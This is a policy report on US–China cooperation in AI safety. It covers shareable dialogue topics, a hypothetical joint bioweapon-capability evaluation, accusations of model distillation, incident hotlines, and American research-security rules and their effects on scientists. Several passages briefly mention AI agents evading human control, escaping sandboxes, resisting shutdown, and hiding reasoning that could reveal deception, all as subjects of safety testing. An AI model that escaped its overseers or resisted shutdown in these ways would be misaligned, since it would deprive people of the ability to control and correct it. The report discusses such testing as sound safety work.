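The comparison with AI works best for safety measures that are separate from the model. RLHF is a weaker match because it helps make a language model useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A standard for protecting a model's weights from theft would be a closer equivalent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on the general design of such protections while keeping their own versions secret, as they already do with cryptography.

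The worry about Pakistan also applies to AI. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese commanders trusted an AI system more because American methods had made it slightly safer, they might use it in weapons before it was reliable enough, and the same could happen in the United States.

The Joint Verification Experiment is probably a better precedent for verification than the locks. In it, American and Soviet scientists jointly developed ways to check nuclear tests, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. With the locks, one country simply gave information to the other.

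### What can experts discuss without leaking secrets?

Guest and Williams drew up a list of subjects for Track II dialogues that would avoid two kinds of leak. One is information about how to build more dangerous systems. The other is information about how capable a country's systems already are, which could show a rival where to attack or what to invest in. Their advice comes down roughly to this:

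| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red-teaming | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Results of experiments on unreleased models |
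| Keeping dangerous AI from others | When researchers should withhold a finding | How a developer protects its model weights |
| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour; preventing power seeking; keeping systems safe when they interact | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
| Testing | How to test whether a model can evade human control | How to test for weapons knowledge or hacking skills |

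Experts can also reveal sensitive information through what they choose to emphasise. If the American participants keep raising AI-designed biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American model has become good at designing them. News that a company has started testing for a particular danger could have the same effect. Fixing the agenda well in advance would make participants less likely to choose subjects because of a recent secret result.

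Guest and Williams consider tests for evasion safer to share than tests for offensive skills because a rival could not easily turn a model's ability to escape its overseers into a weapon. They admit that these tests might also help someone build better AI agents. The distinction has become harder to maintain since the Hugging Face break-in, because an agent that can escape a sandbox may well use the same skills to break into someone else's computers.

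Methods for preventing misuse raise a different problem, because the two governments disagree about what misuse is. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions might, with a few changes, block political questions too.

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares official and company documents. It starts from what the two countries already agree on and suggests who should discuss each topic. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep these capabilities from non-state actors. Governments and companies together would work on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (red-teaming). Industry groups would include Chinese companies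 in talks on content provenance (how to record where a picture or text came from). Track II dialogues would take up newer ideas about safety and governance.

The Oxford and IAPS proposals on dangerous capabilities seem to conflict because they concern different people. Officials can disclose a secret if they think the exchange is worth it, while a professor at a private dialogue has no authority to do so. Still, agreement between two sets of documents shows only that a subject is easy to start discussing. Its details may be just as sensitive as those of a subject on which the governments disagree.

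RAND is more cautious. It would mostly avoid technical subjects and instead discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting, and it expects the United States to learn something in return. All three Chinese AI regulations it considered required some form of incident reporting, so by early 2025 Chinese officials had practical experience with it that the Americans lacked.

### A joint test for dangerous biological knowledge

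Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese one want to test whether new models can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, a capability that would cross one of the red lines drawn in Beijing.

The laboratories first have to agree on what to measure. They might measure how much more a model helps than an internet search does, or only whether it gives out information about dangerous organisms. They would also need to agree on a threshold for concern. Neither side has to reveal much to settle this protocol.

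Writing the questions is much more sensitive. A biologist who knows which steps in making a weapon are hardest will write better questions, but the full set would show a reader where the difficulties are. With the answers included, it could also help train a dangerous model. Each laboratory should therefore write its own questions and keep them secret. The laboratories could exchange rules for writing and marking questions, and practise together on questions about ordinary laboratory work.

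If the questions are secret, neither side can tell whether the other's test is any good. Both could test the same open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, and exchange only total scores. If two models score 35% and 60% on the American test and 38% and 56% on the Chinese one, the tests are about equally hard. If they score 85% and 95% on the Chinese test, its questions are probably too easy. With 200 questions in each test, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. Similar scores would not prove that the tests cover the same dangers, so the laboratories would still need to agree on a list of broad topics.

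The laboratories would then have to decide how hard to try to draw out dangerous behavior, since a dangerous model can look safe if testers make little effort. They could agree on a minimum set of published techniques and let each side add its own without disclosing them. This would keep the most useful techniques secret, but the side with better techniques would tend to report more danger in otherwise similar models.

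Each laboratory could test its own country's models with the same open-source software, so nobody would have to hand over a model. This is realistic because Shanghai AI Lab already uses one such program, Inspect. A more ambitious design would run one side's questions on the other side's model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, so that neither side could see what the other had supplied. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such an enclave can keep test questions private. But both laboratories would have to trust the hardware, which could be difficult if all the chips came from one country.

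The laboratories could report only whether a model crossed the threshold and whether its developer then added safeguards. A detailed score would be more informative, but it would also reveal to a rival how close the model was to being useful for weapons. Even a "yes" would give a rival important information. Governments that will not accept that much disclosure should not start the project, since its purpose is to find dangerous models.

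A developer could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Preventing this would require a way to verify that the submitted and released models are the same. The laboratories might therefore do better to start with verification and apply it to biological tests later.

### Copied models and the case against sharing

Sceptics doubt that a Chinese partner would keep to the limits of a project like this. Chinese safety institutions work under state supervision, and their researchers may be unable to refuse if the government asks for what they have learned. A leak could matter even though Chinese researchers are skilled enough to make most of the same discoveries eventually. RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, particularly if AI progress speeds up. Some people who want AI development to slow down share this concern. Dario Amodei, the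 head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

The sceptics' case grew stronger that month. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The technique is common and legitimate, but the agencies say these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and sent millions of requests, often through resellers that disguised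 their origin.

The agencies describe this copying as the core of the companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. One of the six companies is Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. If a company can support safety in public while secretly copying its competitors, its signature is a poor guarantee that it will respect the limits of a joint project.

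China calls the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error does not show that the accusation is false, but it is a reason to want more evidence about the details.

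The agencies say the copying went through commercial accounts, cloud services and resellers. Even if the accusation is entirely true, cancelling joint papers or dialogues would not close any of these routes. The practice is also not limited to China. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, notes that Elon Musk has admitted using output from OpenAI's models to train models at his own company, xAI. A sceptic could reply that copying by an American competitor does not threaten national security, and that a company willing to break terms of use might break a research agreement too. The second point is a good reason to prefer projects in which a dishonest partner has little to steal.

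Some defences against copying could get in the way of safety research. The agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter" their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Large safety tests, like distillation, involve sending thousands of automated questions, so a developer could mistake a Chinese researcher's test for copying and spoil the results without the researcher knowing. The agencies also say that Chinese companies extract models' step-by-step reasoning. If a developer hides this reasoning to prevent copying, safety researchers can't check it for signs of deception.

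Supporters of cooperation also reply that the two countries need not resolve their wider disputes first. Daniel Castro argued in China Daily in 2025 that they can cooperate on technical safety without having the same laws, according to a summary by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. He recommends joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, and compares this with Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear safety. Incident reporting is the easiest of the three to defend against the sceptics. Red-teaming an unreleased model together would require far more access, and the nuclear comparison does not change that.

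In September 2026, the United States proposed a system to China in which each would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would require very little sharing. Sun Chenghao of CISS told Lim and Kok that it would not depend on strategic trust, only on both sides recognising that they are vulnerable. The two countries could name contacts, agree on classes of incident and set emergency procedures. Each could then explain an incident without revealing how its models work.

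It is less certain that anyone would answer the call. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the new system would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments would use it effectively. He also points out that it does not yet involve private companies, which would often be the first to know that one of their models had escaped.

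## Why do governments restrict academic exchange, and with what rules?

Governments restrict academic exchange mainly because they fear it will benefit a rival's armed forces or industries. American rules seldom forbid researchers to work with colleagues in China. Most either put the federal funding of people who do so at risk or keep certain visitors out of the country. China controls data and travel, and its universities put informal pressure on researchers. An American professor can still legally write a paper on AI safety with someone at Peking University, but could lose a military grant for writing the same paper with someone at Fudan University in Shanghai.

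### How exchange becomes a security matter

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional restrictions seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that the survival of something valuable, such as a state or its economy, is under threat. Securitisation succeeds only if an audience, for instance a parliament or the public, accepts this claim. The government can then take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as acting in secret or cutting short the usual debate.

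In this theory, a government can securitise an issue whether or not the threat is real. The three scholars still thought it was usually better to deal with problems through ordinary politics.

In the case of American universities, the people declaring the threat are mainly officials at the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and members of the House Select Committee on China. They say China endangers America's technological lead and misuses the taxpayers' money that supports it. Their audiences are Congress, which can pass new restrictions, and university leaders, who have to carry them out. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington objects to "overstretching" the idea of national security. Academic critics of securitisation make a similar objection, although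 China's government also restricts exchange on security grounds.

Only some rules about foreign partners count as securitisation. Governments routinely attach conditions to research grants, and asking applicants to disclose a second job is not unusual. The term fits better when officials give universities two weeks to end partnerships, as the Pentagon did in August 2026.

### American rules before 2025

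The American system began with a presumption of openness. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued a directive, NSDD-189, that leaves fundamental research (basic or applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish) unrestricted as far as possible. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the directive is still in force and that export controls follow the same principle. Technology from such research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted secrecy rules. Without the exemption, sharing know-how with a foreign colleague can require an export licence, even if both work in the same American laboratory.

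Congress restricted space research with China early on. The Wolf Amendment of 2011 bars NASA from funding joint research unless Congress and the FBI approve, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times' *美推新法案 阻中國科研竊密* (2026).

In late 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that relied on existing laws. Many of the academic cases concerned minor errors in grant paperwork rather than proven theft, according to *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. The department ended the initiative in 2022 after widespread criticism. The laws remain, and researchers who hide foreign ties from a funding agency can still face legal action.

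In May 2020 Donald Trump used his powers under immigration law to bar Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. The order, Proclamation 10043, does not cover undergraduates. Joe Biden left it in place, but the Select Committee accuses his administration of failing to enforce it, according to Fox News' *US universities training Chinese military scientists on taxpayer dime, committee warns*.

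Disclosure rules developed alongside these measures. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, directed agencies to protect the research they fund, and the Biden administration issued guidance on applying it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then required institutions to have policies on foreign affiliations and conflicts of interest. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, calls these measures the backbone of research security. Yet in the committee's *Chairman Babin Submits Statement for the Record*, he also says that agencies' answers to Congress revealed "significant confusion" about what the rules require.

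Universities must also report large foreign gifts and contracts under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965. In July 2026 the government planned to name 92 foreign funders on its restricted lists and to link their payments to particular universities, according to the Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026).

The two countries still encourage exchange through their Science and Technology Agreement, which they signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024. The renewal added provisions on reciprocity, data and settling disputes, which Quincy considers a good basis for further cooperation. But the agreement now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. It therefore does little directly for AI safety researchers, though it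 shows that both governments still accept some scientific cooperation.

### Visas and the bills Congress dropped

In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By the end of August Trump was saying that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Times Higher Education's *White House warning takes ‘binary view of China research threat’* (2025) calls this an about-turn. The offer was ambitious, since Chinese enrolment peaked at about 373,000 in 2019–20. It did not repeal the 2020 proclamation, so a student with military links could still be ineligible.

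The House of Representatives meanwhile added a much broader restriction, the SAFE Research Act, to its version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The bill, introduced by John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House's China committee, would have barred federal agencies from supporting researchers who collaborated with "foreign adversaries". It would have applied to collaboration in the previous five years, including study abroad and conference participation, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Depending on how officials interpreted it, attending an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai might have made a researcher ineligible for federal support.

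Researchers could have avoided the penalty by ending such ties within 90 days of the law's passage, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Two university associations still objected to the bill's "enormously broad definitions", and Congress left it out of the final act in December 2025. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Congress also dropped a Senate proposal to stop universities that do Pentagon research from signing contracts with certain countries and foreign entities. In the theory's terms, the House accepted both the threat and the exceptional remedy, but Congress as a whole did not accept the remedy.

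In Section 215, Congress extended for one year a limit on Pentagon funding for research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. The Pentagon can waive the limit case by case.

Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would stop federally funded universities, national laboratories and companies from running joint projects, writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with anyone on the government's restricted lists. Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research* says agencies could grant waivers for national security, science or public health if they notified Congress. A waiver for AI safety seems possible on any of these grounds, but a small research group may lack the time or lawyers to obtain one.

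Moolenaar also offered the text as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was deadlocked, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass SIRA. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the final defence act was still unsettled in mid-November, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

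### The Pentagon's list and the 2026 audits

The rule that matters most to joint research now bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that involves working with listed foreign institutions or their employees, or using their equipment. Section 1286 of the US defence act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to identify foreign institutions that threaten the security of its research, and the funding ban took effect when fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, in the version released in July 2026, sets out these terms. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, describes the limit more narrowly, as covering individuals who receive support from a listed institution. Since the Pentagon awards the grants, researchers would be wise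 to follow its broader reading.

The list contains 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. Many are military academies, but some are large civilian universities that do AI safety research. Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are on the list. So are Tianjin University, where researchers built the test for power seeking, and the University of Science and Technology of China, which worked with Microsoft on misuse of AI in science. The list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some of its institutes, but does not name the Institute of Automation, which belongs to CnAISDA. Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab are not on the list.

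Surprisingly, the list includes CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, but not Tsinghua University itself. The Department of War gives no reasons for individual entries. The listing does not stop the dialogue, which is privately funded. But the department warns that collaborating with anyone at a listed institution is a "compliance risk" and may hurt a researcher's chances of federal funding. An American professor with a military grant therefore has a good reason to decline an invitation, even if attending is legal.

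On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions. They also had to review organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded centres that taught language and culture on campuses. The Pentagon gave the universities until 31 August to report their findings, assess whether they had exposed sensitive research, and end problematic partnerships. Those that failed to complete the audit could lose eligibility for federal research funding.

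The Pentagon did not publish the universities' names, but an official gave them to MeriTalk (*Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*). They include MIT, Harvard, Georgetown and Berkeley, which all have groups working on AI safety or policy. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In CityNews' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities’ partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), she says the council helped create the first version of the list of foreign institutions, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research with those institutions. She worries that universities will be blamed for partnerships that began before the list existed.

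On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties it was concerned about, through more than 80 "termination-related actions". That averages fewer than three per university, and the phrase could cover anything from cancelling a research project to letting an old exchange agreement lapse. Some terminations involved partners not on the list, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The Pentagon praised seven universities for going "above and beyond", so it evidently welcomes more caution than its written rules require.

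The list may soon affect AI safety much more. The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* reports that Moolenaar asked the Pentagon in October to add 58 Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, and 62 laboratories. Tsinghua employs two of the founders of IDAIS and belongs to CnAISDA. If the Pentagon agrees, its funding ban will cover joint research with many of the people best placed to bring American safety work to China.

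### China's restrictions

China also restricts exchange, though its limits on people are hard to document because officials rarely publish them. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Like an American visa refusal, such advice could keep Chinese experts from attending a conference.

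China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021, bar some data from leaving the country until regulators have assessed the security risk. In March 2024 the regulators exempted data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or "important data", a legal category for data that could affect national security. A Chinese laboratory could probably send safety test scores to an American partner. Sending records of real users' chatbot conversations would be much harder, although safety researchers often learn more from those.

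In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. This makes it harder for Americans to follow Chinese safety research unless it appears in English or on an open website.

Some of the pressure comes from universities and scientists. Quincy says that some Chinese universities have quietly discouraged their staff from writing with Americans on sensitive subjects, and that researchers fear being accused of disloyalty. It describes the result as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look hostile to the other. Chinese leaders see American restrictions as an attempt to hold China back, so they promote self-reliance, which American officials then take as a sign of bad intentions. This dynamic explains some of what has happened, but China's push for home-grown technology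 began in the mid-2000s, well before most of these American rules.

### The case for restriction

Under military-civil fusion, a Chinese civilian laboratory's work may reach the army whether or not the scientists want it to, so supporters of restriction do not need to show that most Chinese scientists are spies. An American partner usually cannot find out where the knowledge goes. Publishing the results openly does not remove the problem, because collaborators also learn which approaches failed, how to run the equipment and what their partners plan to do next.

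In 2025, the Select Committee's Republicans identified 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations affiliated with China's defence research and industry, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. The subjects included hypersonic technology, semiconductors and AI. In one case, a nuclear scientist at Carnegie Science, a research institution in Washington, worked on Pentagon projects while holding posts at two Chinese institutes.

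The committee also surveyed six American universities and found that all had admitted students from China's leading defence universities. At the University of Maryland, more than a quarter of Chinese students took part in federally funded research in autumn 2024, but the university did not track what they worked on, Fox News reports.

Other cases involve researchers who concealed foreign jobs or money. In October 2026 the House Select Committee on China released more than 700 pages of records from investigations at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science. The committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) reports that some researchers had repeatedly failed to disclose Chinese appointments, pay or membership of talent programmes, through which Chinese institutions recruit scientists from abroad. The best known of these programmes is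 the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Pentagon lists as a threat. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on federal projects.

The evidence of concealment is the strongest part of this case. A funding agency cannot judge the risk of a partnership it does not know about, and several years of omissions are hard to explain as a clerical mistake. But the Ohio State settlement resolved allegations about disclosure and is not evidence that anyone passed technology to China.

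The 1,400 papers show that American researchers worked with defence-linked institutions, but not that those institutions learned anything they could not have read in the published papers. Such work was also legal at the time. Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that the Pentagon should not wait for proof of harm before it stops paying for research with a rival's defence industry. That is a good argument for a rule about military funding, but a weaker one for SIRA, which would apply the same ban to all federally funded research, including work on AI accidents.

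### The case for openness

Quincy argues that American policy is based on the assumption that China mainly copies, when it now leads in many fields. In 2024 China produced 27% of the world's scientific articles, far more than the United States. American scientists who stop working with Chinese colleagues no longer learn early what those colleagues are discovering, while researchers in China can still read what Americans publish. Kerry Brown, a professor of Chinese studies at King's College London, similarly told Times Higher Education that the harder problem now is getting access to China's technology.

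The United States kept some scientific exchanges going with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while closely guarding its secrets. Quincy wants a similar policy, which it calls "smart openness," that would strictly protect the most sensitive research and allow cooperation elsewhere if both sides give equal access. Philip Altbach of Boston College likewise told Times Higher Education that the best policy is to keep research ties with China and verify them.

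Unclear rules can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University says official guidance does not explain how to tell legitimate knowledge sharing from improper use, so researchers withdraw for fear of crossing "an imaginary line". The praise for universities that exceeded the Pentagon's demands will probably encourage more researchers to withdraw.

Quincy's examples of past benefits apply less well to AI. Joint research on folic acid led to vitamin advice that prevented birth defects, and joint work on earthquakes improved warning systems, but neither has much military use. Quincy also notes that Chinese science kept advancing as collaboration with Americans declined. This suggests that restrictions do not slow China much, but it also means that China may not need American partners, in which case Americans have less to offer in return for access.

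Research security rules exist to keep useful knowledge from a rival, but American AI safety researchers often want Chinese developers to use their methods. If a Chinese company learned from a joint project how to stop an AI agent from escaping its sandbox, the project would have succeeded. Quincy does not make this argument for exchange, which is much weaker for methods that also make models more capable. A rule based only on who the partner is applies equally to both kinds of method.

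### Sorting projects by risk

In 2023, Richard Lester and colleagues at MIT proposed in the journal *Science* that universities sort projects with China by risk, so they can refuse dangerous ones without giving up the rest. In 2019, MIT had started giving extra scrutiny to projects with funding from China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. Its reviewers consider export controls, data security, national security and human rights, among other things.

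Suppose an American university applied this approach to four possible AI safety projects, under the rules in force in autumn 2026:

| Project | Partner and funding | Main difficulty | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting AI accidents | Peking University; private foundation | The partner's ties to the state | Go ahead |
| Testing whether open-weight models resist being shut down | Shanghai AI Lab; National Science Foundation | Full disclosure; what access the partner gets to computers | Go ahead with conditions |
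| The same test | Fudan University; Pentagon | The Section 1286 funding ban | Refuse, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver |
| Testing models for knowledge of biological weapons | Tsinghua University; private foundation | Secret questions; possible export licence | Refuse, or have each side write its own questions |

The partner would learn the same things from the shutdown test in both cases, but the decision depends on who the partner is and who pays. Private money would free the Fudan project from the Pentagon's funding ban, but the American researchers would still face the Pentagon's warning about future grants. Private foundations are therefore unusually important to joint safety work, since they can fund projects that federal agencies cannot or will not.

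The questions in the biological test have to stay secret, but export law exempts fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it. Keeping the questions secret may therefore lose them the exemption, and the university would then have to find out whether it needed a licence to discuss the questions with its Chinese partner. Neither side of the debate has resolved this problem. If each partner writes its own questions, there is much less to license.

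Sorting projects by risk depends on universities judging their own work honestly and with enough information. The Select Committee doubts that universities can police themselves, and the missing records at Maryland give some reason for that doubt. Universities also lack the government's intelligence about particular Chinese laboratories. The Pentagon could help by publishing a short reason for each entry on its list. A university could then tell whether CISS is listed for something it did with research or for its closeness to the Chinese government, which American participants in the dialogue already know about.

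## What have restrictions done to research and researchers?

American investigations and restrictions since 2018 have probably made scientists with ties to China less productive, lowered the quality of some Chinese research, and discouraged Chinese students from doing doctorates in the United States. The best evidence comes from biomedicine and science in general, and none of the main studies covers AI safety separately. The evidence for AI is mostly individual researchers' accounts and a dispute in March 2026, when the NeurIPS conference briefly seemed to bar papers from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

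### How to isolate the effect of a restriction

Comparing research before and after a restriction doesn't show what the restriction did, because Chinese science was already growing quickly and the pandemic disrupted laboratories everywhere in 2020. Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that a policy affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that it didn't affect.

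In this invented example, the figures are average papers per scientist per year:

| American scientists | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With partners in China | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| With partners in other countries | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |

Scientists with partners in China published 0.2 fewer papers a year than before, while the others published 0.3 more. The estimated effect is therefore −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 papers a year. If scientists with partners in China had followed the same trend as the others, they would have published 5.3 papers a year, so their output was about 9% lower than expected.

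The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption fails if another event, such as a border closure in China, affects only one group.

It also fails if the policy helps the comparison group. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.3-paper rise in the second row came from foreign scientists who switched from partners in the first group to partners in the second. Without the policy, the second group would have gained only 0.1, so the true effect on the first group would be −0.3, not −0.5. Some of the apparent loss would be research that moved to the second group.

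### American scientists with partners in China

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, began investigating grant holders it suspected of hiding foreign ties. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined whether the investigations affected the output of scientists with Chinese partners, most of whom were never investigated. They used the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. They compared scientists who had Chinese partners with those who had foreign partners only in other countries, which is sensible because scientists who work with foreigners probably differ in many ways from those who don't.

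The scientists with earlier partners in China became less productive relative to the comparison group. The difference was clearer when Jia and colleagues accounted for citations, and greatest in fields that had relied heavily on NIH money and on collaboration with China. The link with NIH money makes it more likely that the investigations caused the difference, since a general cooling of relations would not obviously hurt NIH-funded fields more than others.

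The pandemic is the main difficulty in isolating the effect of the investigations. China closed its borders in 2020, so scientists with partners there may have lost more than those with partners in Germany, for example. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, partly addresses this. It reports that in the fields most affected by the investigations, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did. If the shortfall had already appeared in 2019, the pandemic cannot have caused all of it. But a biomedical paper often takes more than a year to complete, so it would be surprising if the investigations had reduced publications as early as 2019.

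The research team also interviewed scientists, who described reluctance to begin or continue projects with Chinese partners. They had lost talented colleagues and access to laboratories and equipment. SCCEI suggests these losses may do more damage over the long term.

The fall in citations is harder to interpret than the fall in papers. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China now cite American research less often, while Americans on average cite Chinese research as much as before. American scientists with Chinese partners probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so their citations could fall even if their work was as good as ever.

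Jia and colleagues published a later, peer-reviewed version of their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2024. It still mainly covers medicine and the life sciences, where one agency has unusual power over careers.

### Chinese researchers with American partners

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, used Scopus, a large commercial database of publications, to compare Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. After the China Initiative began in 2018, the average quality of the first group's publications and co-authors fell significantly relative to the second group's.

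Part of the fall in co-author quality may simply reflect the loss of American partners. If those partners were stronger than the average co-author available in China, losing them would lower the average even if nobody's own work got worse. The fall in publication quality is better evidence that the research itself got worse, but it may reflect the loss of an American audience as well as American ideas.

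The comparison with Europe could also overstate the harm done by the initiative. Chinese researchers who could no longer work easily with Americans might have turned to Europeans, and European laboratories might have become more interested in Chinese partners as American ones withdrew. Either change could have helped the comparison group. Chinese researchers with American partners also had more to lose from the trade war and visa restrictions, which came at about the same time.

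Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became less productive, but Flynn and colleagues did not find the same decline among researchers in China. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on quality, because the two studies measured different things. Most researchers in China never had an American partner, so losses among the few who did could be too small to show in a national average. A researcher can also publish as many papers as before but have less influence.

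People will disagree about whether lower-quality Chinese research is a bad outcome. Scientists will usually think it is, because a discovery made in Shanghai can be useful in Boston. An official who wants to preserve the American lead might see it as a sign that the policy worked. CSIS, a Washington security think tank, accepts that reducing China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the broader impact, but says policymakers should know how doing so may harm the United States.

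Governments justify the restrictions as a way to protect secrets and delay military projects, but the studies measure only papers, citations and careers. The security benefit could be large, and much of the evidence for it would be classified. But papers in Scopus are a poor guide to military strength, so a fall in their quality is weak evidence that the restrictions made Americans safer.

### Fear without a formal ban

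The losses also affected people whom no rule directly restricted. Flynn and colleagues found that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers based in the United States fell by 8–11%, and that their exit rate rose by 10%. They argue that formal policy changes alone cannot explain this and attribute it to a chilling effect, in which people hold back because they feel the country has become hostile to them.

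The 10% is a relative increase, so the number of additional departures may be small. If 50 in every 1,000 researchers would ordinarily have left, a 10% increase would make it 55. Productivity fell among the much larger number who stayed, which may well have harmed American science more than the extra departures did.

Studies like this usually have to infer ethnicity from names, since databases of papers don't record it. But some people of Chinese descent have European surnames, and some Korean and Vietnamese names look Chinese. Misclassifying these people mixes the groups being compared, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

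*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of Chinese-American scientists, reports that a majority felt a chilling effect from possible federal investigation, although an overwhelming majority still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Some were considering leaving the country, especially junior faculty and people with federal grants. Others, most often in engineering and computer science, were considering no longer applying for federal grants.

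Of these studies' findings, the one about computer scientists is the most closely related to AI. But a single survey cannot show whether people had become more afraid since 2018, and frightened scientists may have been more or less likely than others to respond. Scientists who consider moving to Beijing also may not go, as the modest rise in exits suggests.

AI researchers describe the same caution. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university, whose research is all publicly available, said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren also said he saw very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. His impression fits badly with the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS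 in 2025, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one person's experience.

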